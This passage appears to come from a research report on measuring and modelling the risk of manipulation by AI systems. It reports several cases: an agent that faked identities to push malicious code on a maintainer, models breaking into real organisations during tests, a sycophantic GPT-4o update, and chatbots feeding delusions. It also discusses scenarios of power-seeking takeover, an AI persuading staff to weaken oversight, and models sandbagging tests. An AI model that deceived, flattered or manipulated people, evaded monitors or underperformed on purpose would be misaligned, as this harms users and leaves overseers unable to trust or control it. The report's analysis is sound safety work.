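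Neither discount comes from evidence about this situation. People who ask for help with a recipe don't expect an argument about immigration, and many would ignore it or complain. Subtler methods, such as choosing which facts to include when a user asks about a candidate, would attract less attention but might also have smaller effects. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them. Long-term contact would be expensive for a campaign, they note, but the supplier of an assistant has it in the normal course of business.

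The danger then depends on who controls the assistant. This could be the company, a government with power over it, a rogue employee, an intruder or, if the system is misaligned, the AI itself. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors who took over AI systems on which people rely for political information could quickly run a mass campaign aimed at particular groups. Forecasters could learn little about the probability of this from a campaign's budget. They would need to know how well the company guards the model's weights and instructions, how many people must approve a change, and whether staff would notice an unapproved one.

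Competition between AI suppliers provides less of a check than competition between campaigns. Suppliers compete for users, but only one assistant takes part in each conversation, so someone who uses the same assistant for everything may never hear a reply to its slant. Outsiders could ask each assistant the same political questions every week and publish the differences, which would make a general slant hard to hide. A slant that appeared only for undecided voters in a few districts would be much easier to hide, because a tester would have to pass for one of those voters to detect it.

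The cost of recruitment has never mattered much when the target controls money or a weapon. Even at $3.68 each, a thousand conversations with a bank's employees would cost less than $4,000, and one fraudulent transfer could repay that many times over. The receiving step can still protect an institution if its staff don't answer strangers or if a colleague screens their messages, but it offers no protection against an assistant that the institution has installed for its staff.

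### Loss of trust in all information

All these estimates count people who move towards a position the manipulator wants. Manipulation could also lead people to stop believing anything they read or hear. If supporters of both candidates became equally distrustful, the vote margin would stay the same. But people who ignore all warnings will ignore true ones about floods or epidemics, and voters who dismiss all reports of corruption can't punish a corrupt politician.

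Checking sources is a partial defence at best. VCU News, from Virginia Commonwealth University, describes misgrounding, in which a chatbot cites a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support. In research on medical questions, roughly 50% to 90% of language models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Readers may accept a false claim because its reference is real, or stop believing good references after finding several bad ones.

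Some loss of trust would be useful. If people became more sceptical of chatbots in particular, a manipulative AI would persuade fewer of them, and the expected impact would fall. Loss of trust does damage when people also distrust accurate sources and cannot tell them from manipulative ones.

The usual experiment compares people who talked to a persuasive AI with people who didn't, so it can't measure harm that affects both groups equally. If news of AI manipulation makes everyone more suspicious, for example, the experiment will find no difference in suspicion between the groups. To measure this harm, researchers would have to compare whole communities, as others have done with towns that received Fox News and towns that didn't. That will be difficult now that the same chatbots are available almost everywhere.

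## Incidents and near misses involving deployed systems

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a regulator to estimate their probability by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore also studies near misses, in which some of the steps towards an accident occurred but the accident did not. AI systems have begun to produce near misses too. In one, an AI agent tried to trick a stranger into approving harmful software. However, the records of AI near misses are much poorer than the nuclear ones.

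### How the nuclear industry measures a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its accident precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Analysts record which failures occurred at a plant, enter them into a risk model of that plant, and calculate the chance that they would have led to an accident.

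In 1996, a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor shorted out during a storm and cut the plant off from outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed, and one of the plant's essential circuits had no power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of damage to the reactor core, given those failures, at about 1 in 500. The programme also covers hidden faults. At Shearon Harris in 1991, inspectors learned that part of the emergency cooling system would have failed if needed during the previous refuelling cycle. Events with at least a 1-in-a-million chance of core damage generally count as precursors, and those with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance count as significant.

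Adding these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents. Ten events with a 1-in-1,000 chance each amount to 0.01 expected accidents. If they occurred over 1,000 years of reactor operation, that implies a rate of one accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation.

The number of precursors alone is a poor measure of risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

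The method depends on complete reports and good models. US law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures, and the NRC has inspectors permanently on site who would notice an omission. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Analysts also know roughly how often each pump and generator fails. Nobody has comparable records or models for AI manipulation.

### The agent and the software maintainer

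The clearest near miss involving AI manipulation happened in July 2026, during a test of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own account, *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

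AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

AISI staff searched all 122 runs and counted the actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Subtraction gives the number of runs for the other models and the number of Mythos 5 runs with such actions.

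| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was 8% overall and 21% for Mythos 5. These figures don't measure the rate of manipulation, because some of the 19 actions targeted other AI systems rather than people. The runs also weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

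A precursor analyst would take the false identities and the request as given, then estimate the chances that the maintainer would approve the code, that it would reach users before anyone caught it, and that it would do serious damage. One refusal is very weak evidence about the first chance, since Laplace's rule would still put the probability that the next maintainer approves at one in three.

Human manipulators have succeeded at this step. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source program. Someone using a false identity had added it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

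### From a test rate to a rate in use

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out what the models could do at their most capable. The public doesn't get the models in this configuration. AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agent believed it was acting in a fictional test.

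An invented example shows how much these conditions could matter. Suppose the filters would stop 99% of such attempts, and ordinary tasks provoke them only a hundredth as often as a very hard cyber challenge. The 8% rate would then fall to about 1 in 120,000, which would still mean about eight attempts a day across a million daily tasks. Nobody has measured either adjustment. The rate could also be higher in use than in the test if the person running the agent wanted it to manipulate people.

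An incident rate depends on which runs are counted as well as on the test conditions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about 1 in 47,000, almost 4,000 times lower than AISI's 8%. But Anthropic's figure counts break-ins, not manipulation, and the incidents happened only because a faulty set-up connected supposedly sealed tests to the internet. If most of the other runs had no such connection, the models could not have attacked anyone outside during them. A more useful rate would include only the runs in which an outside attack was possible.

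### Influence operations that developers have disclosed

In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

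In both cases the developer counted only the operations it caught. Calculating a rate would require the total number of operations that used AI, including those that escaped notice or ran on openly available models outside any developer's view. Developers may also catch clumsy operators more often than skilled ones, so the average disclosed operation is probably less effective than the average real one. The reach figures help estimate *N*, the number of people contacted, but not how many changed their minds.

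### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, although not all of them would have used it during those few days. That gives a rough denominator for a rate of harm, but nobody counted the people who adopted a false belief or made a bad decision as a result.

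The incident is more useful as a record of which safeguards failed. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later thought this signal had weakened the model's resistance to sycophancy.

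A single update changed how a model responded to a huge number of users, and the developer's tests didn't catch it. Users noticed because the flattery was obvious. They might not have noticed a model that had become equally good at steering them without appearing to flatter them.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some people have developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. His count has no denominator, such as the number of heavy chatbot users in the area.

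Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots may have harmed their mental health, for example by strengthening delusions. That is about 0.07% of the patients, but it isn't the rate of harm among chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and clinicians wouldn't have recorded every case of harm. The cause is also hard to establish, because someone who is already becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night.

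*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. Every participant had received messages in which the chatbot professed romantic or strong platonic affinity, and messages in which it misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Because the participants were people who had reported harm, this doesn't show that the messages caused it. To find out, researchers would have to check how often chatbots send similar messages to heavy users who come to no harm.

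*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 test conversations. Current chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with these spirals. The tests are useful for comparing models, but because they all come from these 18 people, they can't show how often ordinary conversations become delusional spirals.

### How often conversations distort beliefs or choices

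*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, provides the best available denominator. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

The last column of the table scales the results to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues consider conservative. They scaled only the first row themselves.

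| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had validated. Others quickly regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Typically, the user sought reassurance, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Most of these cases don't look like deliberate manipulation, but a system with an aim of its own could exploit the same readiness in users to believe what it tells them.

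The rates depend on how accurately one Claude model judges another's conversations. Over 95% of the judging model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, so it could still mistake "moderate" for "severe". Even small errors matter when the event is rare, because if the model wrongly detected an adopted false belief in one conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is higher than the reported rate. The researchers reduced this risk by looking for adopted beliefs only in conversations already rated moderate or severe.

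They think the second and third rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell Claude about it. Most users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret and seemed to keep believing them.

A rate per conversation also doesn't convert directly into a rate per person. If someone has 200 conversations a year and each carries an independent 0.048% chance of a distorted belief, their annual risk is about 9%. The true share of people affected is probably much lower, because the same vulnerable users may account for many of the cases.

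The average for Claude may not apply to other products. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion app, whose users talk mostly about their personal lives, could therefore have a much higher rate.

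Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. A developer that trains on such ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o.

### Why the number of reports can mislead

The number of cases on record depends on more than the number that occur:

**recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share of those reported**

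The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Actual cases | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude manipulator | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| The same manipulator after wide press coverage | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| More skilled manipulator | 2,000 | 1% | 10% | 2 |

Press coverage could triple the number of recorded cases even if nothing else changed. A skilled manipulator could do twice as much harm as a crude one but produce a fifth as many reports. A fall in recorded cases could therefore mean that AI systems have become safer or better at manipulation.

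Even fraud victims, who have lost money, often don't report the fraud. Someone who has only changed an opinion has less to notice, and an official who took bad advice from an AI may defend the decision as their own.

Publicity can inflate a trend, but it can also bring real cases to light. The researchers who studied the delusional spirals hope that giving people words for their experiences will help more of them come forward. Investigators also find more cases once they start looking, and AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Reports can also overstate the number of incidents by counting connected events separately, for example by describing AISI's 19 actions as 19 incidents.

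Trends in risk are hard to measure even in the nuclear programme. The NRC changed its reporting rules, selection criteria and risk models so often that Sattison advises against using its early reports to judge whether overall risk rose or fell.

### What a useful register would record

The NRC publishes a searchable database of every precursor since its programme began, described on the web page of NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. A similar register for AI manipulation would need at least the following for each case:

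- **Steps:** what the system did, whom it targeted, which steps succeeded and what stopped the rest.
- **Conditions:** the model version, its instructions, the tools it could use and which safeguards were on.
- **Opportunities:** how many conversations or test runs gave the system a chance to do the same thing, and how many people they involved.
- **Detection:** who noticed, how, and how long after the event.
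- **Harm:** what the target believed or did as a result, and whether it would probably have happened anyway.
- **Links:** which other entries involve the same agent, user or campaign.

Developers would have to report failed attempts at manipulation as well as successful ones. Analysts could then estimate the chance that each near miss would have led to serious harm, and publish their reasoning. Sattison notes that a precursor programme must overcome companies' concerns about confidential information and their fear of repercussions. Chat records also raise privacy problems for users.

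No incident register can include manipulation that nobody notices, but developers could estimate how much goes unnoticed. They could plant known examples of manipulation among the conversations their monitors check and record how many the monitors find. If the monitors found 20% of them, there would be about five real cases for each one on the register. This correction works only if real manipulation is as easy to detect as the planted examples, which is doubtful for a system more skilled at manipulation than the people who wrote the examples.

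## Models that multiply the steps of a scenario

None of the steps towards harm from a manipulative superintelligence has happened yet, so a forecaster must estimate the probability of every one, whereas an analyst studying a nuclear near miss knows that some steps towards an accident have already happened. The usual method is to write down a path from the system to the harm, give each step a probability, and multiply those probabilities together and by the severity of the outcome. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, the first large study to break a disaster down into smaller failures whose probabilities engineers could estimate.

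For three steps *A*, *B* and *C* and a severity *S*, the formula is:

**expected harm = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × S**

P(*B* | *A*) means the probability of *B* if *A* has happened. Suppose two engineers must both approve a request, and each approves half of the requests they see. If they always agree, the second is certain to approve any request the first has approved, so the chance that both approve is 50%. Multiplying 50% by 50% would wrongly give 25%.

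### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith asks how likely AI systems are to seek power nobody meant them to have and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The systems he considers can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.

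| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
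| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the first four numbers also gives the probability of a smaller disaster: 13.5% for at least $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

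He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. His total varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new values for the premises. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole change, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%.

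Like the reference-class estimates of AI takeover, the 5% estimate isn't specific to manipulation. Carlsmith lists persuasion as one of the abilities, but no premise covers how much of the danger depends on it.

### Evidence for the steps of deliberate misuse

Carlsmith's scenario concerns AI systems that act against people's intentions. For people who misuse AI deliberately, Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, set out three questions to answer in order. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use:

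1. Can the system do the harmful thing at all? Testers try to make it do so, even once.
2. How well does it do it, compared with the methods people already have? Experiments and cost comparisons help here.
3. Does anyone use it that way? The evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists and incident databases.

The framework doesn't produce a probability, but it shows which evidence is relevant to each part of a chain. For example, the persuasion experiments described earlier help answer the second question but provide little evidence about how many people would attempt a manipulation campaign.

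A negative answer to the first question is hard to trust. Goldstein and Sastry cite research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, so testers may conclude that a model lacks an ability when they have only failed to find the right words. They suggest that testers leave a safety margin by treating a harm as plausible if a model comes close to causing it and extra training or tools might close the gap. The third question can't be answered before release, when a developer most needs the answer.

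### From a test score to an amount of damage

Several researchers have recently tried to make such models more systematic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes analyses at five levels of detail. The simplest only identifies the worst case, while the most detailed gives a set of curves showing how likely each amount of harm is and how confident the analysts are.

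In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out a full procedure that they developed using cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, such as a particular kind of criminal attacking a particular kind of company. They divide its risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They then use past cases and statistics to estimate each of these for attacks made without AI.

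The next stage connects the scenario to the tests that developers run. Experts might assume that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to produce the malware it needs. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model appears, the hardest of these tasks it can solve determines which estimate to use.

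Each answer is a best guess with a range. A computer draws one value for every input from these ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution, which allows claims such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion of damage a year".

Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging for estimates about cyberattacks, where experts have seen many real cases, but it shows only that he could recognise badly wrong numbers. An expert on manipulation by superintelligent AI would have no real cases to compare the probabilities with.

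### Whether anyone has done this for manipulation

Murray and colleagues believe their method would also suit harmful manipulation, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity researchers have the advantage of a shared, standard list of the steps in an attack, called MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for manipulation.

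*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) is the closest attempt. It describes five scenarios, set in AI companies, in which an AI persuades people to weaken human control over AI. In one, a chief executive relaxes safety standards. In others, an engineer accepts vulnerable code, or a security analyst suppresses important alerts.

These models multiply how often a risky decision comes up by the probability that it goes wrong and the harm if it does. Frequency is easy to overlook. Suppose a company's engineers review 2,000 code changes a year, and an AI has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one accepted in each review. The expected number of bad decisions is 0.2 a year. If the chief executive makes one major safety decision a year and the AI has a 5% chance of talking them into the wrong choice, that adds only 0.05.

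Levy and colleagues divide the second factor further. The person has to discuss the subject with the AI, the AI has to attempt persuasion, the attempt has to work, and the organisation has to carry out the decision. A failed attempt may lower the risk, because a bad argument can make the person more suspicious.

In a survey, eight researchers estimated these quantities and ranked the scenarios by risk. Almost every scenario received every possible rank, from most to least dangerous. The survey is a first step and does not cover persuasion of the general public. No published model yet seems to convert a manipulation test score into an estimate of the amount of harm.

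Akbulut and colleagues' measurements of manipulative tactics and changed choices could supply such a score. But results from harmless experiments may not apply to real harm, so an expert would have to estimate the link between the two.

### A worked example

In the example below, an AI manipulates a few people who control something dangerous, such as a weapon or the restrictions on the AI. A mass campaign would need different steps, like those in the earlier calculation of the cost of changing votes. **Every input is invented for illustration.** Each probability assumes the steps above it have happened, and the three values in a row are equally likely.

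| Step | Low | Middle | High | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, someone builds an AI that manipulates far better than any human | 20% | 40% | 80% | 2% |
| It tries to manipulate people who control something dangerous | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| At least one of them gives way | 5% | 20% | 80% | 7% |
| Nobody stops the consequences in time | 10% | 30% | 90% | 5% |
| Harm if all of this happens | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 79% |

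A simulation would pick one value from each row at random, multiply the five, and repeat. The rows have only 243 possible combinations, so the exact answer is easy to calculate. The expected harm ranges from $25,000, if every value is low, to $2.3 trillion, if every value is high. The median is $240 million, and the mean is about $42 billion.

The mean is 174 times the median because a few very large results dominate it, as in the earlier table of outcomes. Only 32 of the 243 combinations exceed the mean. Someone who multiplied the middle values would get the median and greatly undervalue a safeguard.

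The last column shows how much each row contributes to the spread of the results, measured on a logarithmic scale because the inputs multiply. Severity accounts for nearly four-fifths of that spread. If we knew the harm would be $100 billion, the mean would fall to $1.2 billion. Fixing any one probability at its middle value would leave the mean at $24 billion or more.

### Missing routes and too many steps

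The product is the probability of one path to disaster, and there could be others. Carlsmith describes his estimate as a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he considers, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises.

A model can include several independent routes by calculating the chance that at least one succeeds, as in the earlier example of fifty people who could each grant a dangerous permission. It can also include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that including this term is normal practice, but set it to zero for simplicity. In the worked example, the average probability of the whole chain is 1.2%. A 1% chance of some unlisted route would raise the total to 2.2%, and there is no good way to decide whether 1% is right.

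Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that many current models may give only lower bounds. A high enough lower bound can justify a precaution, but a low one can't justify releasing an AI model.

Another objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", is that an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps. This happens because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If they say 90% for steps that are really 99% likely, five steps give 59% instead of 95%, and ten give 35% instead of 90%.

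Carlsmith tried to guard against this by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be more informative. He also points out that a short argument can have the opposite fault of hiding how many separate things have to go wrong.

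### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage while seeking power. Governments in that world have presumably ignored or mishandled a series of warnings. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number. The number can also be too high if the damage would shock governments into acting and the reader doesn't allow for that.

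The survey by Levy and colleagues may show the same problem. Researchers who gave low estimates wrote mostly about obstacles, such as the difficulty of evading systems that monitor for manipulation. Those who gave high estimates seemed to assume that the AI had overcome the obstacles, and considered how persuasive it would be. Some of their disagreement may come from answering different questions. Survey designers could avoid this by stating which safeguards have failed before asking for each probability.

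### Inputs that rise and fall together

The worked example assumes that the rows are independent. They probably aren't, because an AI that is better at winning people over is probably also better at keeping them from raising the alarm. If the third and fourth rows are always low, middle or high together, the mean rises from $42 billion to $72 billion. If all five rows move together, the mean rises to $768 billion. The median remains $240 million in both cases.

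Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, although abilities tend to improve together as AI systems advance. One reason is the work of estimating how inputs are related, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Analysts can account for some of this dependence by adding the shared cause to the model, for example by making several steps depend on the AI's skill, but then they have to estimate the skill and its effect on each step.

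If an AI deliberately underperforms in tests, every probability based on its scores will be too low. This shared cause of error is a particular problem when estimating harm from manipulation. Murray and colleagues' risk model assumes that test results are accurate. They expect that if a risk model included the chance that tests understate an AI's abilities, that chance would matter more than any other input.

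### Severity and harms that compound

Severity is often the least certain input, as in the worked example, and the simulation methods are weakest at estimating it. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect describe uncertainty about the average harm from a successful attack, not how much harm varies between attacks. They warn that leaving out this variation probably understates the total when the distribution has a heavy tail, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

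Carlsmith estimates the probability of a fixed outcome instead of an amount of harm. A government could do the same for manipulation by asking for the probability that losses exceed $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion. Separate estimates would make the uncertainty easier to see, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of the largest losses.

A model that multiplies the steps toward a single harm can also leave out how harms combine. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause several problems at once, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and wider access to dangerous weapons, and that together these might do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He assumes that power remains spread among many people and institutions, so his argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence taking over.

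As an invented example, suppose that a manipulation campaign alone would do $10 billion of harm and an epidemic alone $100 billion. If both happened, many people would refuse vaccines, and the total would be $400 billion. Neither estimate includes the extra $290 billion. If each event has a 10% probability, the separate estimates add up to $11 billion of expected harm. If the events are independent, both occur with a probability of 1%, and the interaction adds $2.9 billion. If they tend to happen together and the probability of both is 5%, the interaction adds $14.5 billion, more than the two separate estimates combined.

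Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and leaves aside ways AI might help, such as by detecting disinformation. An analyst would also have to include the interactions that reduce harm. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, so in practice a model can include only the few that seem most important.

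### Finding the disagreement and the most useful test

Even when the final number is unreliable, the steps can show why people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 5% may agree about everything except whether staff would report a strange request, and they can then look for evidence on that point. Levy and colleagues traced much of the disagreement among the researchers they surveyed to different views of how persuasive an AI would be in each setting, and they propose experiments to measure this.

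Some comparisons don't depend on the uncertain inputs. In the worked example, a safeguard that halves the chance that nobody stops the consequences also halves the expected harm, whether that harm is $240 million or $42 billion. Staff training that makes people a fifth less likely to give way reduces the expected harm by only a fifth. The safeguard reduces the harm more in all 243 combinations, so if the two measures cost the same, a company can choose between them without knowing the severity. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models' estimates of annual damage can differ widely even when both models show that the same safeguard works best.

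The model can also show which measurement would be most useful. Severity matters most in the example, but no experiment can measure it in advance. A realistic exercise with consenting staff could provide evidence on whether people give way. The mean would fall to $6 billion if the exercise showed that the low value was right, and rise to $95 billion if it showed that the high value was right. A $20 billion safeguard that prevented all of this harm would be worth buying only in the second case. Settling whether anyone will build such an AI would matter less, because the mean would fall only to $18 billion or rise only to $71 billion.

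Numbers also make it easier to discover that a model is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when recorded damage stays the same, which would give analysts good reason to revise it. Analysts could test a model of AI-assisted fraud this way every year, although unreported losses would make the result less clear. They might never be able to test a model of an AI that manipulates an official into causing a catastrophe, so they need other grounds for trusting its inputs.

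## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

A model of AI manipulation requires probabilities for events that have never happened, and analysts usually get them by asking people. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from specialists. Researchers have used it to forecast volcanic activity and to estimate how much illness contaminated food causes. The more careful procedures also test whether the specialists are overconfident, which is hard to do for AI manipulation.

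### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who have answered similar questions well:

1. The analyst writes the questions of interest, which nobody can answer yet, and a set of calibration questions on related subjects. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. Each expert answers with a range instead of a single number. Usually they give a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
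3. The analyst counts how often the true answers fell in each part of the expert's ranges, and converts the counts into an accuracy score between 0 and 1.
4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight, except that anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets none. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

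With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 true answer below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value. The accuracy score depends on how far the real counts depart from this pattern:

**T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ/mₖ)**

*n*ₖ is the number of true answers that fall in part *k* of the ranges, and *m*ₖ is the number expected there. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The two experts below are invented.

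| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Expert B was overconfident, since half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only a tenth of them. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get nearly 1,000 times B's weight.

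Experts often do badly on this test. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, put ten calibration questions to panels in four European countries and counted an expert as accurate if they scored above 0.05. The British panel had two such experts and the Spanish panel had none. The French and Italian panels had one each, so a single person received all the weight in each panel. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were accurate.

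In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke report that the weighted answers did better than a simple average in all but one of those applications. But this comparison uses the same calibration questions that determined the weights. A fairer test would use the questions of interest, whose answers researchers seldom learn. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse. It also reports that Bolger and Rowe think ten calibration questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

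The bigger obstacle to calibrating experts on AI manipulation is finding suitable questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal calibration question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. An analyst could ask how many points the next leading model will shift opinions in a published experiment, or how much money the FBI's next annual report will attribute to AI-related fraud. Good answers would show that an expert understands current systems, but they would be weak evidence that the same expert can judge a far more capable system, or the damage that follows when an official takes its advice.

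An expert's errors on such questions would also tend to be correlated. If the next generation of models is unexpectedly persuasive, a careful expert may get ten questions about it wrong for that one reason, but the usual scoring treats these as ten independent errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the score could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three social-science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 calibration questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional question about the same models would add less information than the one before.

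### The IDEA protocol

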